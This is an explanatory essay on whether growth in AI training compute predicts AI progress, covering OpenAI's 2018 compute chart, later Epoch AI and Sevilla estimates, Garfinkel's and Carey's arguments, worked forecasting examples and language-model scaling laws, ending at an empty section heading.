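# Whether Trends in Computing Power Can Predict AI Progress

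## What the question is and where it came from

Modern AI systems learn by doing arithmetic on large amounts of data. Researchers call the amount of arithmetic, or the hardware capacity to do it, *compute*, and they count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers step by step until it does its task well, and outsiders can often estimate the number of operations from a published paper. Forecasters like compute because they can estimate it this way, plot it over time and extend the trend, while ideas have no good unit of measurement.

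Many forecasters treat growing compute as evidence that much more capable AI systems are on the way. Skeptics argue that knowing how much compute various groups have may help very little in predicting future progress. The argument took shape in 2018 around one chart.

### OpenAI's 2018 analysis

OpenAI published the chart in *AI and compute* in May 2018. It showed fifteen well-known AI systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it. Where a paper described the system fully, OpenAI counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the days of training, and the share of peak speed that the chips probably reached (usually a third).

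For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a chart whose values span a factor of more than 100,000.

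Training compute doubled every 3.4 months along the line of best fit. It rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. OpenAI compared this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which would have yielded a sevenfold increase. (The original wording, which AI Impacts quotes, gave a 3.5-month doubling time for compute and an 18-month one for Moore's law, which would have yielded a twelvefold increase. Compute grew much faster than Moore's law in both versions.) Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to run more chips in parallel and organisations being willing to pay for them.

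OpenAI concluded from this that, as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities". That conclusion depends on three assumptions: that the trend will continue, that more compute will keep improving capability at about the same rate as before, and that the largest single training run is the right quantity to track. OpenAI defended the first at some length, citing new chip designs and the world's trillion-dollar annual hardware budget. It said much less about the other two, writing only that more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance "within many current domains" and that compute per model is the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

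OpenAI also cautioned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last or what would happen while it continued, and that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms. In an appendix, it listed important results that had needed hardly any compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, which by OpenAI's figures is about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used.

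### A slower trend in a larger dataset

OpenAI's sample had only fifteen systems, picked partly because they used a lot of compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 "milestone" systems, chosen mainly for citations, historical importance or an advance on the best previous result. Between 2012 and 2022, training compute in this larger sample doubled every 5.7 months, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 6.7.

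The difference between doubling every 3.4 months and every 5.7 months compounds: over five years, the faster rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the slower rate by about 1,500.

When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's window, from AlexNet to late 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's original figure. The estimates differ because of the period covered and how the systems are grouped. One reading is that a single trend slowed down. Sevilla and colleagues instead prefer the reading that around late 2015 a few corporations began building models ten to a hundred times larger than the rest, so a line fitted through both groups was too steep. When the groups are fitted separately, computing power doubles every five to six months for ordinary systems and every ten or so for very large ones. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they first decided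 by eye which systems counted as very large and then chose the statistical cut-off to match, so the ten-month figure deserves less trust than the rest.

The newest estimate comes from *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the most widely used database of AI training runs. It puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models (those among the most capable at their release) at fivefold a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed models are limited after early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

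| Estimate | Systems counted | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | about 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 milestone systems | Sept. 2012 to Dec. 2017 | 3.7 months | about 9.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 91 milestone systems | 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 months | about 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 unusually large systems | Sept. 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | about 2.3× |
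| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5.2 months | about 5× |

The growth is fast by all of these estimates, though slower than OpenAI first reported. Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that it had stalled after 2018, but Sevilla and colleagues attributed his result to a small sample and the assumption of a single trend. These estimates don't establish what the growth is evidence of.

### Three positions in a footnote

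Ben Garfinkel took up that question in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a December 2018 guest post on the AI Impacts blog. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most of what people can do. Garfinkel's main argument was that the same data can support a pessimistic reading, in which AI had been getting less out of each unit of compute than people thought.

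His last footnote adds a different complication. OpenAI's data describe only the best-resourced projects, he points out, so their relevance depends on what one thinks drives progress:

- Progress may be mostly a matter of what the single least constrained team can do at a given time. Then the growth of the largest training runs is plainly relevant.
- What counts most may instead be something like the typical amount of compute that talented researchers have. Then OpenAI measured the wrong groups, and a survey of ordinary laboratories would be worth more than a chart of record-setters.
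- Or the compute available to various groups "can't tell us much at all". Then a survey of ordinary laboratories would help no more than the chart did.

Suppose the largest training run grows a hundredfold over the next few years while the hardware of a typical university group stays the same. Someone who thinks the leading team sets the pace should expect a good deal of progress, and much more than someone who thinks the typical researcher does. If cheap hardware instead spreads to thousands of researchers while the largest training run stays the same size, the second person should expect more progress than the first. Someone who thinks groups' compute is almost useless for predicting progress would give about the same forecast in both cases.

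Garfinkel raises this last possibility without defending it, and nothing in the post suggests that he holds it. In his main argument, he assumes, as OpenAI did, that growing compute is one of the main drivers of progress. The case for this possibility therefore has to come from other sources.

### A strong claim and a weak one

"Can't tell us much at all" is loose wording, and people can agree with it while meaning quite different things.

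The *strong skeptical claim* is that data on groups' compute should not change any reasonable forecast of AI progress, whether the data cover the largest training runs, the hardware totals of companies or countries, or the budgets of typical laboratories. One good counterexample would refute a claim this broad. A forecaster might have sound reasons to think that a certain ability appears at a certain scale of training, and then learn that a company will reach that scale three years earlier than expected. If the forecaster should then predict an earlier date for the ability, the strong claim is false. To defend the claim, someone would have to argue that nobody could have sound reasons for linking an ability to a scale of training in this way.

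The *weak skeptical claim* is that such data change forecasts only when combined with other evidence, and often only a little. The other evidence might concern how much capability extra compute adds, how fast methods improve, or how long anyone can afford the growth in compute. The first part of the claim is close to a truism, since using any number to forecast an outcome requires some belief about how the two are connected. The second part, that the change is often small, is worth testing. The size of the change could differ between a forecast for next year's leading model and one for the state of the field in 2040.

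### Training, inference and available compute

Much confusion in this debate comes from using "compute" for several quantities. *Training compute* is the number of operations used to train one model. *Inference compute* is the number used to run the model afterwards, such as when a chatbot answers its users. *Available compute* is all the hardware capacity that a group can use for training, experiments and running models. OpenAI's chart and its successors show training compute, while Garfinkel's footnote refers to the computing power available to groups, and evidence about one can be misleading about the other.

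They do not even share a unit. Training compute is a count of operations, and available compute is a speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives that speed in H100-equivalents: how many Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI processor, would match a group's hardware in peak operations per second. To turn capacity into training compute one needs to know how the group uses it:

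training compute = chips assigned to the run × peak operations per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. No company devotes its whole fleet to training one model, but if OpenAI had done so for 90 days at a third of peak speed, the run would have used roughly 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a ninth as much.

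One reason is that a company can own far more or far fewer chips than its AI developers use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, but much of that served cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. A list of chip owners would also almost entirely miss OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, because they own very little hardware and rent nearly everything they use.

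AI companies also need compute to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D).

Only a minority of the R&D share goes to the final training runs behind released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The sample is small, and the figures are in dollars, not operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

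Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, based partly on projections that OpenAI had shown to investors. The final training runs for several models together cost around half a billion dollars, or about 7% of the total.

Training compute and total R&D compute can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI thinks it likely that developing GPT-5 took more compute overall, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have seen a decline and missed the growth in total spending.

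### Efficiency and capability

The experiments help improve *algorithmic efficiency*, which is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a fixed level of capability. Better methods and better data both raise it. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Suppose a developer uses ten times the compute of the base year, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter. Effective compute has then risen fortyfold, although a chart of raw FLOP would show only a tenfold rise.

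Grok 4 may be an example. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements, but this is unconfirmed because nobody outside the companies can compare their methods directly.

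A forecast of AI progress also needs a measure of capability. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Another measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours.

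## What compute data could tell a forecaster, in principle

Part of this dispute is about logic, and a forecaster can settle that part without measuring anything. Data are *informative* about an outcome if learning them changes the outcome's probability, given what the forecaster already knows. Write O for the outcome, D for the data and K for the existing knowledge, and let the vertical bar mean "given". Then D is informative when

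P(O | D and K) ≠ P(O | K)

How much a forecaster learns from compute data depends on what they already know. A chart of training compute won't change the forecast of someone who already knew the growth rate, but it may change the forecast of someone who had guessed a much slower rate. Compute data can also help with prediction even when compute doesn't cause progress. Suppose a company orders more chips because its unpublished experiments look promising. Outsiders who learn of the order have some reason to expect good models from that company, even if the extra chips turn out to add nothing.

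The strong skeptical claim requires O and D to be independent for every outcome that counts as AI progress, every dataset on any group's compute, and every reasonable state of knowledge. The earlier counterexample, an ability that appears at a certain scale of training, refutes this claim even if nobody is sure that training scale matters.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the ability will appear by 2030. She gives 20% credence to the theory that the ability depends on scale, and 80% to compute being irrelevant to it. She then learns that a company will reach the required scale in 2028, earlier than she expected. If the theory is right, the chance rises to 60%; otherwise it stays at 30%. Assuming the news doesn't change her trust in the theory, her forecast becomes 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. The change is small, but under the strong claim her forecast should not change at all.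 It would stay at exactly 30% only if she gave no credence to this theory or to any other on which compute matters.

The one exception is when two theories would change a forecast in opposite directions by equal amounts, so someone who partly believes both keeps the original number. This is a coincidence of that person's weights, and a forecaster with different weights would still change the forecast. The exception matters because people did draw opposite conclusions from OpenAI's chart.

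### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Garfinkel argues that the chart can just as easily mean that extremely capable systems will come later than people had thought, although most people who saw it took it to mean they would come sooner. Observers in 2018 already knew what AI systems could do, so if compute had grown faster than they believed, those achievements had taken more compute than they believed, and each unit of compute had produced less progress. Faster growth is also harder to sustain. So if compute is one of the main drivers of progress, progress should slow down fairly soon, while AI is still at a disappointing level.

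Garfinkel regards this as more or less the default interpretation, because people read similar trends that way in other fields. Drug developers worry about "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that drug development has progressed only steadily even though research spending has grown exponentially and discovery technology keeps getting more powerful. He also cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2018 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which is similarly gloomy about agriculture and chip manufacturing. Since quickly rising inputs worry people in all these fields, anyone who treats them as good news in AI should explain why AI is different, and Garfinkel allows that a good explanation may exist.

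For the point about sustainability, he relies on Carey (2018). *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates how long anyone could afford the growth. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year, while its price was falling only tenfold every four to twelve years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million, including preliminary runs. At that pace, a single experiment would cost $20 billion in 3.5 to 4.5 years, about the whole annual research budget of Amazon or Google. In five to six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by another three or four years. For the trend to continue beyond about a decade, the economy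 would have to grow tenfold a year.

Carey says these are upper limits, since companies might lose interest much earlier. The growth rate of compute doesn't give an end date by itself, so Carey combines it with evidence about prices and budgets to get one.

Someone who lowers a forecast of AI progress because compute grew faster than expected is still treating compute data as informative. This pessimistic reading therefore does not support the strong skeptical claim that the data is uninformative.

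Other readings are also reasonable. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses the disagreement as a formula: Capability = Compute × Algorithms. If Compute was higher than people thought, then either Algorithms must be lower or Capability must be higher than they thought. Garfinkel lowers the estimate of Algorithms because people had already observed Capability, while the essay's author at first raised the estimate of Capability instead. Which revision is right depends on how precisely anyone could observe capability. In 2019 there was room for doubt, and the author admits to judging capability largely by how impressive the major papers seemed. Even so, the essay concedes that lowering Algorithms is probably the right default.

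A commenter on the essay adds that the right correction depends on how the forecaster made the earlier forecast. Someone who extrapolated from the visible progress of AI, without knowing how fast compute was growing, should now expect advanced AI later. The essay's author instead asked when AI systems would have as much compute as a human brain, and on that approach faster growth brings the date closer.

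### The brain as a threshold

Garfinkel describes in a footnote what an argument from the brain's computing power would have to establish:

- (a) an estimate of the least computing power needed for a system that can do what the brain does, from evidence unrelated to the current returns on compute;
- (b) a case that this much compute will be available before growth hits its limits;
- (c) a case that having it would be nearly sufficient to train, quickly, systems that can do a large portion of what people do.

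The evidence in (a) must be unrelated to current returns. An estimate of the threshold from neuroscience meets this requirement, because news of faster compute growth doesn't change it. If a forecaster instead estimated the threshold from how much more compute present methods would need at their present rate of improvement, the same news would lower the estimated returns and raise the estimated threshold, and the pessimistic reading would apply again.

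A forecaster who accepts all three conditions should move the predicted date by years on learning the true growth rate of compute. The waiting time is the distance to the threshold, in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude that compute gains each year. Carey took the median of a set of published estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain, 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and multiplied it by the eighteen years of a human childhood. The result is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, roughly 3.5 orders of magnitude more than AlphaGo Zero used. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment would reach that threshold in three and a half years if compute grew tenfold a year, five years if it grew fivefold, and almost twelve if it doubled.

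Garfinkel doubts, however, that anyone can make all three compelling at once, and the wide range of estimates that Carey used for (a) supports his doubt. They run from 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. If the lowest is right, AlphaGo Zero had already used enough compute in 2017 for an eighteen-year childhood, whereas the money would run out before anyone reached the amount implied by the highest. *On AI and Compute* favours figures of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>, because simulating a physical brain in detail takes far more computation than the brain usefully performs. Carey himself mentions this as a reason his figures might be too high.

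It is also unclear how long the imaginary brain should run. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman after about 2.5 million games, which would take a person 300 years at an hour a game. If AI systems learn other things that slowly, the requirement rises from eighteen years to 300, although at the 2018 growth rate this adds only fourteen months to the wait for enough compute. Simulating the brain's evolution would take at least 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> petaflop/s-days, which Carey thought was decades away regardless of spending.

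Condition (c) is the hardest to meet. Carey's childhood figure comes with the assumption that the AI system learns as efficiently as a child does, starts with similar built-in knowledge and gets similar data. Compute buys none of these things directly. His median works out at about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Grok 4's training run came close to that, yet Grok 4 had no clear lead over models trained with less. This counts against a sharp threshold at that particular level, though with estimates spread over eleven orders of magnitude a defender can always place it elsewhere. (The later "biological anchors" forecast spread its bets over many such levels.)

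Garfinkel also argues that even if someone already believes in a compute threshold, the data may show them that compute will reach it in five years rather than ten, but don't make it more likely that the threshold exists.

### A worked example

The pessimistic reading is easier to judge with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose that capability, measured in points on some index, grows each year by

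r × g + s

where g is the number of orders of magnitude by which compute grows in a year, r is the number of points gained per order of magnitude, and s is the number of points a year from everything else, such as better methods that would have come along anyway. Capability has been rising by 12 points a year while compute has grown tenfold a year. Tenfold is one order of magnitude, so g = 1, and all that the record shows is that r + s = 12. Here are two ways to make up the 12:

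| Source of the progress | r | s | Points a year if compute keeps growing tenfold | Points a year if compute growth falls to twofold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly compute | 9 | 3 | 12 | 5.7 |
| Mostly other things | 3 | 9 | 12 | 9.9 |

(Twofold growth is 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, so the first figure in the last column is 9 × 0.30 + 3.)

Compute data add to a capability trend mainly when compute growth is about to change. If compute keeps growing tenfold, both rows give the same 12 points, and a forecaster could get that figure by extending the capability trend without any compute data. If compute growth is about to fall, extending the trend still gives 12 points, which is too high on either row, and it matters a lot which row is right.

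Garfinkel's reading applies when s stays at 3 and the forecaster is wrong about past compute growth. Suppose she believed that compute had grown twofold a year. She would have attributed 9 points a year to only 0.30 orders of magnitude of growth, which makes r 30. She then learns from OpenAI's chart that growth has been tenfold. If she kept r at 30, she would predict 30 + 3 = 33 points a year, but capability has risen by only 12 points a year while compute grew tenfold, so she must lower r to 9. If she thinks that spending limits will soon cut growth to twofold, her forecast for the years after the cut falls from 12 points a year to 5.7.

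The optimistic reading of the chart gives a prediction of 33, which is wrong unless capability was higher than anyone had noticed.

### Drivers that rise together

A slowdown would also help show which row of the table is right. If compute growth fell to twofold and capability growth then fell to 5.7 points, r would have to be 9. The measurements would need to be accurate, because an error of one point in each of the two growth figures could change the estimate of r by almost three. As long as everything grows steadily, forecasters don't have even this limited evidence.

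In practice the drivers of AI progress rise together, because the same money pays for all of them. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, while its staff grew about 2.3-fold. When chips, researchers and capability all grow at steady rates, any split of the credit between chips and researchers that adds up to the total will fit the data. More years of the same trend don't help, because they only give the same equation again, r + s = 12.

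The invented example also makes s too independent. Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments take compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this thought to its limit. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute. The algorithmic-efficiency part of this, which they call A, improves at a rate that depends on itself and on E, the compute spent on experiments:

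dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>. This rate can stay constant only if A<sup>β</sup> grows as fast as E<sup>λ</sup>, so efficiency ends up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total R&D compute, both parts of effective compute rise and fall with that total. The time horizon and R&D compute have each grown at a roughly constant rate since about 2019. From this, the researchers derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

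In the invented example, this would be a third row with r = 12 and s = 0. It fits the past as well as the other two rows, and it gives 3.6 points a year if compute growth falls to twofold.

A slowdown in compute growth could delay AI milestones by years. Whitfill and colleagues compared a simple extension of the time-horizon trend with a forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the second forecast, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability on those tasks is delayed by seven years. The delays are longer if each further order of magnitude of compute also yields a little less progress than the last, for which they found weak evidence. In that case, 50% reliability on week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

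This result relies on the assumption that compute is the only thing holding back better methods. Whitfill and colleagues chose it because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, and they acknowledge that others dispute it. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods ever faster without needing much more hardware. The steady trends of 2019 to 2025 can't test the assumption, for the reason the table illustrates, so the researchers looked at model families that share a method and differ in size, which provide a different kind of evidence about r. In an appendix, they let research staff contribute as well, and find that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation gives research staff two-thirds of the weight, although it cites Ho and Whitfill, who give two-thirds to compute. Swapping the weights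 would bring the result closer to 50%.

Attempts to separate these contributions using company records have run into the same problem. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model. In the basic version, compute and labour are substitutes, so a company short of chips could compensate by hiring. The other version accounts for the need to scale up experiments as leading models grow. In that version, compute and labour are complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back research even if a company hired more people. The two versions give opposite answers from the same data, and the answer largely determines how much a compute slowdown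 would slow AI progress.

Ho and Whitfill find problems in the data on both research inputs and outputs. Measuring only a company's own compute and staff leaves out the ideas it takes from others. Language models, for example, use residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past a layer of the network), which owe a lot to work in computer vision, and OpenAI often draws on academic research. Counting academic work would probably lower the measured growth of research inputs and so raise the estimated returns on them. For outputs, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, so they had to assume that the rate was constant, which they consider weakly supported. Their estimates are so uncertain that they can't tell whether doubling research effort would more than double efficiency or less than double it.

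### When compute growth changes

This matters more now than in 2018 because compute growth at the leading companies may soon change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the rest of the industry because they started small. Together they probably used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry that supplies them. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

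Growth in the chip capacity added each quarter has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives another reason to expect slower growth: bigger projects take longer, and investors unsure of their returns will prefer to see the results of each step before paying for the next.

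How much a forecast should change depends on how much compute growth slows and how much of AI progress comes from compute. A drop from fourfold to threefold growth a year cuts the growth rate by about a fifth, from 0.60 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. If compute accounts for a quarter of current progress, as in the second row of the table, progress slows by 5%. If it accounts for three quarters, progress slows by 16%, and if it accounts for all of it, by 21%. Few forecasters could detect the smallest of these effects in noisy benchmark data. A drop from fourfold to twofold growth would be easier to detect, because it would slow progress by between an eighth and a half, depending on compute's share.

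### What the skeptic's arguments support

A skeptic can argue that hardware totals are misleading because the chips a company owns can differ from those its AI developers use. The gap is wide at both Google and Meta. At the end of 2025, Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s, more than OpenAI rented, but outside estimates from mid-2025 assigned about half of Meta's compute to recommending posts and ads. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic.

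For a forecast based on growth, though, the share of a company's chips that goes to its AI laboratory matters only when it changes. If the laboratory always gets half, its compute grows as fast as the company's. If its share rises from a quarter to a half, its compute doubles without the company buying any more chips, and the ownership figures miss the increase. Meta may have made such a shift in late 2025, when it began to favour its most advanced AI work. The argument therefore supports only the weak claim, that the figures should be corrected and trusted less, because they still carry some information.

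The objection that forecasters have measured the wrong group can be made stronger. The compute used in record-setting runs grew tenfold a year from 2012 to 2017, mainly because a few organisations spent more. A laboratory with a fixed budget gained compute only as prices fell, which on Carey's figures meant a tenfold increase every four to twelve years. If ordinary laboratories produce most of the progress, OpenAI's chart was close to useless. But this objection assumes that somebody's compute matters and that a survey of the right laboratories would improve the forecast. It therefore counts against one dataset and contradicts the strong claim.

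The remaining objection is that nobody knows the returns to compute. In the worked example, a forecaster who gives even odds to r = 9 and r = 3 should expect 7.8 points a year after a fall to twofold growth. Her range is wide, but she has no reason to go back to 12. The strong claim would need r to be zero for every group whose compute anyone could measure, and uncertainty about r doesn't establish that. The objection does give the weak claim solid support, since compute data are worth little to a forecaster without some estimate of r, and past trends don't supply one. Ho and Whitfill propose to get better estimates through experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve their methods. They warn that experiments are limited too, because someone has to pay for a training run at the scale of the largest models to check whether an improvement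 still works there.

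## Experiments that vary compute and hold the method fixed

Experiments can separate the effect of compute from the effects of everything else that improved alongside it, which forecasters can't do from past trends alone. Researchers choose one recipe, meaning a network design, a source of data and a training procedure, and train a family of models that differ only in scale. They fit a curve to the results, extend it to predict how a larger model will do, and then train that model to check the prediction. Because the researchers set each model's compute and keep the recipe fixed, any improvement must come from the added scale. In the invented example above, they measure r for one recipe and keep s at zero.

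### How loss falls with compute

Researchers usually measure success in these experiments by the *loss*. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 20% has a loss of 1.6. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates the loss to a model's size, data or training compute.

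Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The models read up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The shape of a model hardly mattered: with the number of parameters fixed, making the network deeper or wider changed the loss by only a few percent. Scale mattered a lot, and the loss fell along a smooth curve:

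L = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup>

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, spent as efficiently as possible. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 at 1 petaflop/s-day and 2.37 at 10. The ratio between them is 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11% from any starting point. In this example, the typical probability of the right token rises from 7.0% to 9.4%. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, or about a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending at the upper end, though they knew it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

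### Bigger models or more text

Training a transformer takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, using a larger model therefore means training it on less text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found instead that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so each should rise about 3.2-fold when compute rises tenfold.

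Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers lower it as training goes on, and the 2020 experiments used the same schedule in every run. Partway through a long run, the learning rate was still high, so the model performed worse than it would have at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. This skewed the recommended split towards model size.

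Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On average, 73 forecasters had predicted that the best model in June 2023 would score 63.4%. Chinchilla exceeded that score fifteen months early.

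Their formula has separate terms for size and text:

L = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no one can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

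These constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β in the 2022 paper had increased the error. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The old constants implied that a model should be trained on around 70 tokens per parameter. The new ones imply about 20, which matches Chinchilla's own training and the recommendation of the other two methods in the 2022 paper, so the main finding still holds.

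The table shows how ten times the compute changes the loss under each formula. The last two rows start from Chinchilla and increase model size and training text by the same factor.

| Formula | Loss before | Loss after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, from 1 to 10 petaflop/s-days | 2.66 | 2.37 | 11% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published constants | 1.94 | 1.86 | 4% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected constants | 1.97 | 1.92 | 3% |

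The losses in the first row aren't directly comparable with the others because that experiment started from much less compute and used different text. Most of the 1.97 is E, which no amount of compute can remove. The part above E falls by a third, from 0.157 to 0.104, while the total loss falls by 3%.

The corrected formula also gives Gopher a loss of 2.00 and implies that a balanced model could reach the same loss with roughly half the compute. The returns to compute therefore improved a good deal without new hardware, simply because researchers learned to allocate compute better. Those returns also became more dependent on the supply of text. A hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text under the 2022 advice, compared with about three times as much under the 2020 advice.

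Developers have since moved away from the balanced split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with many users also pays each time the model runs, so it may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size, trained on four times as much text, uses the same training compute and costs about a quarter as much to run. If the corrected formula still holds that far from the balanced split, the smaller model's loss is 1.99, which a balanced model could reach with half the training compute. Someone who knows only the training compute can't tell whether the company built the smaller model or the Chinchilla-sized one.

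### How far a fitted curve can reach

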